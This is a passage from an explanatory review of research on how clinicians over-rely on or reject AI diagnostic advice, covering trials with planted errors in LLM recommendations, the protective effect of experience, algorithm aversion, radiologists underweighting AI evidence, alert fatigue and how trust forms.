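0.7 × 0.1 ÷ (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21

The clinician should accept the AI's answer, even though it will be wrong about one time in five. An experiment would count each of those cases as overreliance. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, so they had some reason to think the AI was better than it turned out to be. That doesn't excuse a score of 19.8%, but part of the drop seems to reflect a sensible inference from misleading early results.

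### A trial of planted errors in LLM advice

An LLM gives advice as a written argument, which a physician can check against the patient's history. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of what happens when that argument is wrong. The trial ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025, and its results were published in *NEJM AI* in 2026.

The 44 physicians in the study had all completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written cases). For each one, they could choose to consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. Half the physicians, the control group, received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. They meant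 the errors to be subtle but clinically significant, and to be ones a trained doctor should be able to identify.

The main outcome in Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025) was a score for diagnostic reasoning. Physicians earned points for naming up to three plausible diagnoses, for listing findings for and against each, for their final choice, and for proposing sensible next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

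In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the control group scored 84.9% on average and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians in the control group chose the right leading diagnosis 90.5% of the time and those in the other group 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

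These averages probably understate how much a planted error lowered scores. Only three of the six vignettes in the second group contained one. If the errors didn't affect the other three, the loss on the flawed vignettes must have been about twice the average, or 23 to 28 points depending on whether one doubles the raw or the adjusted difference. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70% of participants in either group consulted ChatGPT. The errors can't have misled physicians who never read them, so the loss among those who did was presumably larger.

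Every group had AI advice, including the control group, so the trial measures the harm of errors in that advice rather than the harm of using AI. Even an AI with errors in half its recommendations would have helped the physicians if they scored 65% on their own, but hindered them if they scored 80%, and the results are compatible with either.

Twenty hours of training didn't make these physicians immune to wrong advice, but the trial doesn't show that training is useless. As Sánchez notes, it had no untrained group for comparison, and untrained physicians might have done worse. The same team has since tested whether a nudge at the moment of decision reduces the problem, in a trial of 72 physicians (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

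ChatGPT-4o is an old model by now, but this matters less than it would in a test of accuracy, since the researchers wrote the errors themselves. Newer models would change how often such errors occur. They could also affect how readily physicians notice them, since a more accurate model might well make physicians less suspicious.

### Is this only the effect of wrong information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, object that the trial shows only the general effect of wrong information, not an effect specific to AI. A doctor who read the same mistake in a referral letter, or heard it from a colleague, would presumably also do worse. Qazi and colleagues can't rule this out, because nobody in their trial received the planted errors from a person.

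Gaube and colleagues made that comparison, and their result mostly supports the objection. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whether participants thought it came from an AI or from a radiologist. But among the internal and emergency physicians, the effect of the label was fairly close to statistical significance (p = 0.081), so the label could have a modest effect that the experiment was too small to establish.

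Changing the label also tests only the effect of the AI's reputation, because participants in both groups read the same suggestions, written by the same experts. An LLM's advice may differ from a colleague's in other ways, such as being longer, more fluent and more assured. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. Researchers could test it by giving physicians the same planted errors in two versions, one in the LLM's prose and one in the clipped style of a colleague's note, and pairing each version with each label.

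The objection also applies less well to errors of omission. Unlike a wrong diagnosis, an unmarked cancer on a mammogram isn't itself wrong information. It misleads only a reader who believes that when the machine leaves no mark, there is nothing to find.

If the objection is right about errors of commission, "automation bias" is the wrong name for what the trial found. The physicians relied too much on wrong advice, but they may have had no special tendency to defer to a machine. If doctors are too accepting of suggestions in general, teaching them about the weaknesses of LLMs won't help much. A habit of checking every suggestion against the patient's findings would protect them from bad advice, whatever its source.

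A colleague who is wrong misleads the few doctors who ask him, but a widely used AI that misjudges a certain kind of patient can give thousands of doctors the same wrong advice about every such patient. Gaube and colleagues also point out that physicians typically review a case themselves before asking a colleague, while an AI's suggestion may be available before they start.

### Whether experience protects

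In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. Three more recent studies allow a similar comparison. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers (the professionals who take X-rays). The participants judged whether X-rays of hands, arms and elbows showed an abnormality, first alone and then with feedback from an AI. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

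In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined scans of blood vessels in the brain for aneurysms, which are weak, bulging spots in an artery wall. Some of the AI's findings were false alarms. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), Leroy, Lee and colleagues had 21 clinicians and trainees decide whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. The researchers' software underlined relevant sentences in the child's records and suggested a diagnosis.

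The table compares the least and most experienced groups when the advice was wrong. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for unaided judgement.

| Task and measure | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, right category | 19.8% | 45.5% |
| Chest X-rays, right diagnosis | about 38% (internal and emergency physicians) | about 50% (radiologists) |
| Limb X-rays, right answer | 59.0%, then 49.4% (students) | 68.6%, then 64.3% (qualified) |
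| Brain scans with a false alarm, rated unremarkable | 63.3%, then 23.3% | 63.3%, then 63.3% |
| Autism referrals, right decision | 0 of 4 | 4 of 6 |

All five comparisons differ in the same direction, but some are very weak. In the autism study, the figures of 0% and 66.67% come from just ten decisions, and one right answer from a trainee would have raised the 0% to 25%. Leroy and colleagues report a statistically significant interaction between training and the correctness of the advice, but an exact test on those ten decisions alone gives a p-value of about 0.08.

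One of the autism cases shows how little can be concluded from such small numbers. The researchers had mistakenly left a sentence in a child's notes stating that the child had autism, while the software suggested that the child didn't. Two of the six participants who saw the software's suggestion got the case right, compared with three of the six who worked without it. That difference of one person is weak evidence that participants trusted the software over the notes, especially since both of the fully trained clinicians in the unaided group were also wrong.

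Rainey and colleagues' results are more informative because they include each group's accuracy before the feedback. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 among qualified radiographers. When it was right, accuracy rose by 13.0 points among students and 14.7 among qualified radiographers, even though students were more likely to say the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds (32.7% against 19.3%). If that pattern is real, the qualified radiographers were better at judging when to switch, rather than just more reluctant to do so.

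However, the differences in accuracy between the two groups weren't statistically significant. Each participant saw only three examinations, and 43% of them used a mobile phone, which is poorly suited to finding fractures. Before any feedback, participants overall were right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

The brain scans provide the strongest evidence that experience protects against wrong advice. Very experienced readers rated as many scans unremarkable with the false alarms as without them, while the inexperienced readers' count fell from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30. The false alarms included normal variants that a specialist will have seen many times, such as a funnel-shaped widening where one artery branches off another. On mammograms, the choice between BI-RADS categories is often a matter of degree, so an experienced radiologist has less basis for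 rejecting a suggestion that is one category too high. This might explain why experience protected readers fully on brain scans but only partially on mammograms, though with three readers at each level of experience, the brain-scan result could also be due to chance.

Even on mammograms, more experienced radiologists followed the AI less when it suggested too high a category. Dratsch and colleagues scored how far readers followed this advice, and the average was 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. Experience therefore probably offers some protection, mainly where the clinician can recognise the particular mistake. It is a poor reason for hospitals to let senior staff skip the checks, since the most experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms.

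### From planted errors to practice

Researchers plant errors in the advice because real ones are too rare to study in a short session. The advice was wrong in 25% of cases in Gaube and colleagues' experiment, 30% of the later mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' study, and 50% of the vignettes in one group of the LLM trial. The 14-point average loss in the LLM trial depends partly on that error rate. If the AI had been wrong in 5% of cases, and each error had misled physicians just as often, the loss would have been about 1.4 points.

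In practice, though, each error might mislead clinicians more or less often than it does in studies. People who see a wrong suggestion in every second or third case may become suspicious. In Rainey and colleagues' study, average trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale after three examinations. A clinician whose tool errs once in a hundred cases may go for weeks without a reason to doubt it, and could be less prepared for an error. On the other hand, she can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, none of which a vignette allows, and she knows that a mistake could hurt someone.

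Real AI errors may also differ from the ones Qazi and colleagues planted, which a trained doctor should be able to find. Some real mistakes are so absurd that nobody would follow them, and others concern images so ambiguous that the clinician has no better information than the AI. Acceptance of planted errors is weak evidence of how clinicians respond to either kind.

Test sets also contain far more disease than a normal day's work. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that extra cancers in a reading list subconsciously shift a radiologist's threshold for calling something suspicious. A radiologist who expects many cancers will be more likely to believe a false mark and less likely to accept an unmarked image as clear. Experiments with these test sets could therefore overestimate errors of commission and underestimate errors of omission.

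The evidence on mammography comes from real patients. If radiologists with AI support overlooked many cancers they would otherwise have found, more women should have been diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. Sánchez reports that the Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women found 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI support. Some readers may still have missed unmarked cancers because of the AI, but any such losses were probably small or offset by the extra cancers that AI support helped to find. LLM advice has no comparable result, because the randomised trials of it that Sánchez reviews all used vignettes.

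## Why clinicians reject correct advice

In the studies that Cabitza and colleagues pooled, medical professionals who had made a wrong diagnosis usually kept it even when the AI was right. Fear or dislike of algorithms is only one possible reason. A clinician may also be too sure of her own reading, or may have stopped looking at alerts after hundreds of false alarms.

### When people avoid an algorithm and when they prefer one

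*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with laboratory participants and online workers. In the first, 361 people played a university admissions officer and predicted how well business students would do. A statistical model made predictions from the same application data. Each participant first saw how the model had done on 15 applicants, how they had done themselves, both, or neither. They then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

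People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it was far more accurate than the participants. Its predictions correlated with the students' success at 0.53, compared with 0.16 for the participants'. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, but people who saw both were still among the least likely to bet on it. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own, larger errors barely affected people's confidence in themselves.

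Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference, for advice from an algorithm over advice from people. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them advice that was off by one pound, and let them revise the guess. Participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. When 119 researchers predicted the result of a similar experiment, on average they expected people to prefer the human advice.

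Logg and colleagues point out that the two findings are compatible. Their participants had no feedback on the algorithm's accuracy. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also preferred the model or were indifferent before they saw any results.

Logg and colleagues found that 88% of people chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. They also found that 70 US national security professionals, who make forecasts for a living, gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made the professionals less accurate.

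| | Favours acceptance | Favours rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with the algorithm | None yet | Has seen it make mistakes |
| Alternative to its advice | Another person's judgement | One's own judgement |
| Person receiving the advice | Lay person | Experienced professional |

A clinician who has used a tool for a few weeks usually fits the right-hand column on all three counts. That makes rejection more likely but not certain, since two thirds of Logg and colleagues' participants still chose the algorithm over themselves. People can also favour their own judgement without fearing for their jobs, since the participants in these experiments had only a small bonus at stake.

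Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly (*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 2016). Clinicians can already change or overrule most of the advice they get, so one might expect them to use it readily.

### Dermatologists who kept their own diagnoses

The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* hardly used the AI's advice. Each of the 223 participants judged 24 images of skin lesions in 2023 by placing a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant". They then saw the AI's rating and could move the slider. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate, and had set it to misclassify five of the 24 images.

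The dermatologists were right in about 64% of cases before the AI's advice and 65% after it. If they had always followed the AI, they would have been right in 79%. In 1,384 cases the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the dermatologist switched to the right answer in 139 of them (a relative AI reliance of 10.0%). In 569 cases the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist kept the right answer in 487 of them (a relative self-reliance of 85.6%).

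In the example of 200 cases used earlier to explain these ratios, a clinician with those rates would get about 141 right:

115 + 45 × 0.100 + 25 × 0.856 ≈ 140.9

That is an accuracy of 70.5%, compared with 70% for a clinician who never follows the AI and 80% for one who always does.

The dermatologists gave up 14% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but only 10% of their wrong answers when it was right. The two ratios therefore add up to 0.96, and someone who switched at random would score about 1. So the high self-reliance doesn't show that dermatologists are good at spotting the AI's errors. The paper reports that they moved the slider further towards correct advice than towards incorrect advice, but the difference was very small.

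Part of this pattern may come from the scoring. A rating counted as correct only if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or no higher than 40 for a benign one. A dermatologist who lowered a benign lesion's rating from 75 to 45 had taken much of the AI's advice but still counted as wrong, while one who raised it from 38 to 42 counted as abandoning a correct answer. The scoring can't explain most of the rejection, though, because on average the dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's rating.

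More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less, and those who generally trusted technology relied on it more. Neither enthusiasm for technology nor a liking for hard thinking made a significant difference. The questionnaires didn't cover blame or replacement.

A simpler explanation is that the dermatologists knew how accurate the AI was but not how accurate they were themselves, since they got no feedback until the end. Suppose a dermatologist believes she is right 90% of the time and disagrees with an AI that is right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, she should think that she is probably the one who is right:

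0.9 × 0.2 ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

If a dermatologist is actually right only 64% of the time, the same calculation gives a 0.31 probability that she is right when she and the AI disagree. In the experiment, dermatologists were right in 29% of disagreements. A dermatologist who overestimated her own accuracy could therefore have reasoned correctly about the AI and still rejected most of its corrections. The study can't show how many did, because it didn't collect dermatologists' estimates of their own accuracy.

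### The same result from an AI and from a dipstick

The dermatologists may also have rejected the advice because it came from an AI. To test that, researchers have to vary the source and keep the accuracy the same. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, did this with 372 Danish primary care physicians from about a fifth of the country's clinics. The physicians read short cases of possible urinary tract infection, gave a diagnosis and a treatment decision, and answered again after receiving a test result. Some physicians saw the result presented as an AI prediction, and others saw it presented as a dipstick test, a strip doctors commonly use to check urine for signs of infection.

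The physicians changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick. If a dipstick result moved a physician's estimate of the chance of infection by 20 percentage points, the equally accurate AI prediction would typically move it by about 12.

About a third of the physicians largely ignored the AI, and they could account for most of this gap. If a third didn't respond at all and everyone else treated the AI like a dipstick, the average response would be 33% lower. For it to be 41% lower, the others would have to respond about 12% less to the AI than to a dipstick. This is a rough calculation, since some physicians probably ignore dipsticks too. Administrative records show that this third worked in clinics that used less technology, but otherwise resembled the rest in their clinical practice and prescribing.

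The AI predictions led to more antibiotic prescribing than the dipstick results did, although doctors who are sceptical of AI might be expected to treat patients much as before. Huang and colleagues attribute this to how physicians processed the information. Those who used the AI ignored that its positive and negative results weren't equally informative. For example, a doctor who treats a negative result as weak evidence against infection when it is strong may prescribe antibiotics to a patient who doesn't need them. When a second result only repeated the information in the AI prediction, physicians also counted that information twice.

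This is the clearest evidence here that clinicians discount advice because of its source, but it doesn't prove that they object to algorithms as such. Danish doctors know the dipstick well, whereas the AI was new to them, and they may have doubted that it was as accurate as the researchers claimed. *AI adoption in primary care* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2025), the registration of the experiment, describes both the patients and the AI tools as hypothetical, so no doctor could have used the tools before. A third group given the same result from an unfamiliar laboratory test would show whether doctors distrust AI in particular or new tests in general.

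Clinicians don't always discount AI advice. In Gaube and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, labelling the advice as coming from an AI did not significantly change accuracy.

### Radiologists who give the AI too little weight

Rejection can also be partial. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. They estimated the probability of each condition and decided whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The AI, a 2019 academic model called CheXpert, used only the X-ray but was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured against the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

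Showing radiologists the AI's predictions brought their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but didn't improve their accuracy on average. Adding the clinical history improved their accuracy by 4%.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source. They worked with odds, meaning the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The AI's prediction should multiply a radiologist's odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that prediction is when the condition is present than when it is absent. In logarithms, multiplication becomes addition, and the model that fitted best was:

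log of final odds = 0.88 × log of own odds + 0.26 × log of the AI's likelihood ratio

If a radiologist's own assessment and the AI's prediction are independent, both weights should be 1. Suppose she puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 9. Her odds should rise to 9 to 4, or 69%. With the weights from the experiment, her estimate rises only to about 34%. An observer who recorded only whether she called it pneumonia would say she had ignored the AI, although her estimate rose by 14 points.

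Underweighting alone can't explain why average accuracy didn't improve. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a person who makes only this mistake still benefits from the AI, just less than she could. The harm came from a second mistake. The radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, but the two overlap because both come from the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist sees a hazy patch and thinks disease is fairly likely, while the AI puts the probability at 30%. Most patients don't have the disease, so 30% on its own would be a reason for concern. But if the AI's 30% already takes the same patch into account, it should lower her estimate. Seeing AI predictions between 20% and 60% raised radiologists' estimates on average, whereas correct reasoning would have lowered them. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain,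 and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Telling these radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore address only one of their mistakes. They would gain more from its confident predictions, but its uncertain ones could also mislead them more.

In a survey at the end of the experiment, only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to help in clinical practice, so most of those who gave it too little weight probably weren't hostile to it. Offering some radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, which suggests that lack of effort wasn't the cause.

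Agarwal and colleagues also considered fear of liability. A radiologist who worries about being sued for missing a disease might raise her estimate of its probability when the AI's estimate is higher, but refuse to lower it when the AI's is lower. The participants did lower their estimates when the AI gave a very low probability of disease, so they did not only revise upwards. But nobody could sue them over an old X-ray in an experiment, so fear of liability may still matter in practice.

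Overconfidence has more support. Agarwal and colleagues cite Martin (2026), who found that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the AI. That fits the explanation suggested above for the dermatologists. If that explanation is right, showing clinicians how often they are wrong may reduce underreliance as much as showing them how often the AI is right.

### Alert fatigue

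The advice in these experiments was usually right. When most alerts are false, as in the earlier sepsis example, staff respond to them less and less, which is called alert fatigue.

Take an alert that catches 95% of patients with a condition and stays silent for 90% of those without it. The share of its alerts that are true depends on how common the condition is:

Share of true alerts = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

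For 10,000 patients, this gives:

| Patients with the condition | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,900 | 800 | 70% |
| 200 (2%) | 190 | 980 | 16% |
| 40 (0.4%) | 38 | 996 | 3.7% |

The same software's alerts are correct about seven times in ten in an intensive care unit where a fifth of patients have the condition, but only about once in 27 on a ward where one patient in 250 has it. Better sensitivity would hardly help on that ward. Among 10,000 ward patients, even if the software caught all 40 who have the condition, only 3.9% of its alerts would be true, because it would still give false alerts for about 10% of the other 9,960. Raising specificity from 90% to 99% would bring the share of true alerts to about 28%.

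Staff learn to ignore such an alert because their own experience gives them no reason to act on it. A nurse who checks 20 alerts on the ward in the last row has a 47% chance of finding that all of them were false, in which case she could not distinguish the alert from one that never works.

Ignoring the alert can be partly rational. If each check takes five minutes, staff spend more than two hours on checks for every true case. That time is well spent if the patient would otherwise go unnoticed and die. But if staff would have recognised 30 of the 38 patients anyway, the alert helps them find only eight more. Each of those eight takes nearly 11 hours of checking, which leaves staff less time to care for other patients.

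The habit becomes irrational when staff ignore the information an alert does provide. Even on this ward, an alert raises the chance that the patient has the condition from 0.4% to 3.7%, about ninefold. A 3.7% chance may not justify a full work-up, but it could justify a glance at the chart. Staff may also apply the habit to a better alert that looks the same on the screen.

A nurse who stops checking an alert's warnings also stops learning whether they are true. If the hospital fixes the alert and half of its warnings are now true, she won't notice, because she still dismisses them. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments were wrong to abandon a model that outperformed them. Staff who abandon a poor alert, by contrast, may be right at first but become wrong if they keep ignoring it after it improves.

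### Fear and reasoned refusal

A clinician may refuse an AI's advice because she fears that it will replace her, that she will take the blame for its mistakes, or that she will lose her skills by using it. These fears may be reasonable, since courts and colleagues may blame her and some clinicians may lose skills. But they don't show whether the AI is right about a particular patient. A doctor who worries about her skills could practise reading scans without the AI on some days and still accept a correct result on others.

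Reasoned refusal is based on doubts about the tool's accuracy for particular patients. A doctor might say that the developers tested it on outpatients, while her patients are in intensive care, or that it is never given the clinical history. Agarwal and colleagues' results give some support to the second objection, since access to the history made radiologists more accurate. That objection justifies giving the AI less weight only in cases where the history matters.

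Both clinicians reject the advice, and both may say that the tool is unproven. They should react differently, however, when something changes:

| What changes | Reasoned refusal | Fear-driven refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A good local study finds the tool accurate | Declines for the kinds of patient studied | Stays about the same |
| The hospital credibly promises that using the tool won't cost anyone a job or bring blame, but gives no new evidence of accuracy | Stays about the same | Declines |
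| The tool turns out to be reliable for some patients and unreliable for others | Continues mainly where the tool is unreliable | Continues for all of them |

The first test works best if the clinician says in advance what evidence would satisfy her. A radiologist might agree to use a tool that detects brain bleeds if it finds at least 95% of them in the hospital's own scans. If it does and she then asks for 99%, lack of evidence probably wasn't her main objection. She could still have a good reason for raising the bar, such as learning that the study left out patients who had recently had brain surgery.

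The study also has to be large enough to justify a change of mind. If a tool finds all of 10 bleeds, it could still miss about a quarter of bleeds in the long run, because a tool that bad would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. A radiologist can sensibly remain unconvinced by that result. If the tool finds all of 100 bleeds, the long-run miss rate that would give the same 5% chance is about 3%, and a blanket refusal on grounds of accuracy becomes much harder to justify.

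Clinicians who still refuse a tool after a good study supports it aren't necessarily acting out of fear, either. Most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who saw both sets of results saw the model outperform them, and many still bet on their own forecasts, though they had no job or reputation to protect. The second test is therefore needed, in which a hospital promises that no one will lose a job. If the radiologists then start using the tool, fear of replacement was probably part of the problem. If they don't, they may be attached to their own judgement, or they may not believe the promise.

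If nurses dismiss a larger share of alerts on days when more fire, even though the proportion of true alerts stays the same, the number of alerts is probably causing alert fatigue. If they dismiss mainly false alerts, regardless of how many fire, they are using the alerts well.

Asking clinicians why they reject correct advice is easy, but their answers are not fully reliable. Surveys probably understate fear, because it is more acceptable to tell a researcher or a head of department that you want more evidence than that you are afraid for your job. Clinicians may also be unaware of their reasons. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, few radiologists called the AI inaccurate, yet on average they gave its evidence less than a third of the weight they gave their own. A hospital that relied on their answers would conclude that it had little underreliance.

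## How training, colleagues and experience change trust

Before clinicians first use an AI tool, they form a view of it from colleagues, the hospital's announcement and other software they know. Using the tool then gives them their own evidence, which can be misleading. Months of use may also weaken the skills they need to judge the tool.

### Beliefs before first use

In interviews, clinicians mostly want proof that an AI tool works before they trust it. *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* reports what 11 health professionals said would make them trust a tool for ruling out narrowed heart arteries. Ten named evidence that it works, five wanted colleagues to trust and use it, and three mentioned good experience of their own. A senior cardiologist in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* said that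 an AI "needs to prove that it works safely in our patients and in our hospital."

These demands are sensible, but surveys also link trust to other factors. In *How physicians embrace AI*, the strongest predictor of physicians' trust was how easy they thought AI was to use, with a coefficient of 0.277. If that is on the usual standardised scale, a physician one standard deviation above average on ease of use would be about a quarter of a standard deviation above average on trust, other things being equal. The attitudes of colleagues and institutions also mattered.

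That effect is modest, but ease of use has little to do with whether a diagnosis is right. If the effect holds in practice, a hospital could raise trust in an inaccurate sepsis alert by giving it a cleaner screen. The same redesign would help if staff were neglecting an accurate alert because it was awkward to use.

Evidence of accuracy can lower trust. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a 2024 experiment, clinicians rated their trust at 4.65 on average when the screen included the system's performance figures and 4.95 when it showed the Centor score, a simple checklist that doctors already use for sore throats. The figures may have been lower than the clinicians had assumed, in which case their trust became better calibrated as it fell, but the ratings alone can't confirm this.

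Surveys of experience are just as hard to interpret. In *Factors Associated With Professionals’ Context-Specific Trust in AI-Based Screening*, a survey about autism, professionals with more years of practice trusted AI less. In *Perceptions of health care perceptions regarding trust in medical artificial intelligence*, which surveyed 165 professionals and students in Spain in late 2024, familiarity with technology was associated with more trust. The two results are compatible, since a clinician can have decades of practice and know little about AI. But neither survey establishes causation. Familiarity may build trust, or people who already trust AI may use it more. The autism researchers suggest that experienced professionals' lower trust could be well-founded scepticism. That is possible, but they would need to show that these professionals reject a larger share of the wrong results than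 of the right ones.

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of acute care, found that only 47% of respondents agreed that AI gives reliable and accurate insights. One nurse put their trust in AI at 50% and still went through the reasoning for each patient. Trusting every tool at 50% would ignore differences in quality, so the nurse's habit of going through the reasoning is much more useful than the number.

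### When colleagues' opinions are good evidence

A clinician can learn more about a tool by asking colleagues than from her own use alone. If the tool is wrong in 2% of cases, she has a 36% chance of encountering no errors in her first 50 cases. Ten colleagues with 50 cases each will together have encountered about ten errors, enough to see whether the tool tends to fail on, say, patients with metal implants.

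That works only if the colleagues pass on what they saw. If one respected consultant tries the tool on ten patients and likes it, and four others adopt it on her word, a newcomer will find five satisfied users whose confidence rests on the same ten patients. "Which cases did it get wrong, and how did you find out?" is a much better question than "Do you trust it?", because a colleague who can't answer it probably hasn't been checking.

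### Why outcomes can fail to correct a false belief

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether clinicians discover a bad tool by watching what happens to their patients. They ran two experiments with 223 people recruited through the online platform Prolific who described themselves as physicians. The average participant had more than ten years' experience.

Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive." The participant decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered. The labels did not predict how patients responded to the drug. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect.

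At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The right answer was the difference between the two recovery rates:

| | Share treated | Average rating | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| First experiment, "lowly sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second experiment, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
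| Second experiment, "lowly sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and continued to do so after seeing 60 outcomes. In the second experiment, they also came to believe that an ineffective drug worked.

One reason is that they treated most of the patients the AI had marked, so they rarely saw what happens without treatment. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and left three untreated. With a 20% recovery rate, there is about an even chance that none of those three recovers, which would make the drug look better than it is.

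The physicians' own choices also made the labels look right. Because they gave an effective drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, more of those patients recovered:

- "Highly sensitive": 0.893 × 70% + 0.107 × 20% ≈ 65%
- "Lowly sensitive": 0.557 × 70% + 0.443 × 20% ≈ 48%

A physician who looked only at which group did better would conclude that the AI had been right. To find the error, she had to compare the treated patients in the two groups, who recovered at the same rate.

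However, the missing comparison can't be the whole explanation. In the second experiment, recovery didn't depend on treatment, so the physicians' choices couldn't make one group do better than the other. The physicians also had a decent comparison, because they left about 19 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated, and about 13 of those would have recovered anyway. They still rated the drug at 47 for this group.

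They may have judged the drug by how often treated patients recovered, without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway. This would explain why their ratings for "highly sensitive" patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are both close to 70%, the share of treated patients who recovered. The treated recovery rate was also 70% in the other group, so something else, most likely the label, must have lowered the ratings for that group.

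Vinas and colleagues favour the explanation that frequent treatment and frequent recovery together create an illusion that one causes the other. In their second experiment, physicians who treated more patients in a group also rated the drug as more effective for that group. The correlation was 0.57 for "lowly sensitive" patients and 0.23 for "highly sensitive" patients. But a physician who already believes in a drug will also prescribe it more often, and the researchers accept that their design can't prove which came first.

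Some of this persistence was reasonable. Nobody told the participants whether the AI had been tested, and they probably assumed it had. In the first experiment, a physician who compared recovery among the patients she treated in the two groups would often have found a gap of about 14 percentage points by chance. Such a gap isn't enough evidence to reject a classification she believes has been validated, but chance variation is a much weaker justification for rating a useless drug at 68.

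The result also doesn't show special deference to AI. The same team found the same pattern among ordinary internet users in 2025, when it had not yet described the classification as the work of an AI. The researchers asked participants to rate the AI's reliability only in the first experiment. Participants rated it at 3.65 out of 5, but those who rated it higher didn't follow the labels significantly more.

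Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was very artificial, since a real doctor knows the patient's history and has more than two options. But the same problem arises in practice, because advice often determines which patients get a test. Suppose an AI selects patients for a follow-up scan and flags 100 out of 1,000. Of those 100, 20 have the disease, as do 18 of the 900 it doesn't flag. If doctors scan everyone who was flagged and one in ten of the others, they will find 20 cases among the flagged patients and about two among the rest. The AI will seem to have caught 20 of 22 cases, or 91%, when it actually caught 20 of 38, or 53%. If the missed disease takes years to cause symptoms, doctors will trust the tool more as they gain experience with it, because they won't see the cases it missed.

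They could correct this with the data they already have. They scanned a tenth of the unflagged patients, so if they chose those patients at random, they should count each case found there ten times. Few people do that in their heads, so someone has to collect the comparison deliberately.

### Lectures, practice and feedback

Clinicians can learn in a lecture that an AI misses small bleeds or invents references, but this general knowledge isn't enough to identify a particular wrong answer. In the Pakistani trial, the physicians who followed planted errors had all completed a 20-hour course.

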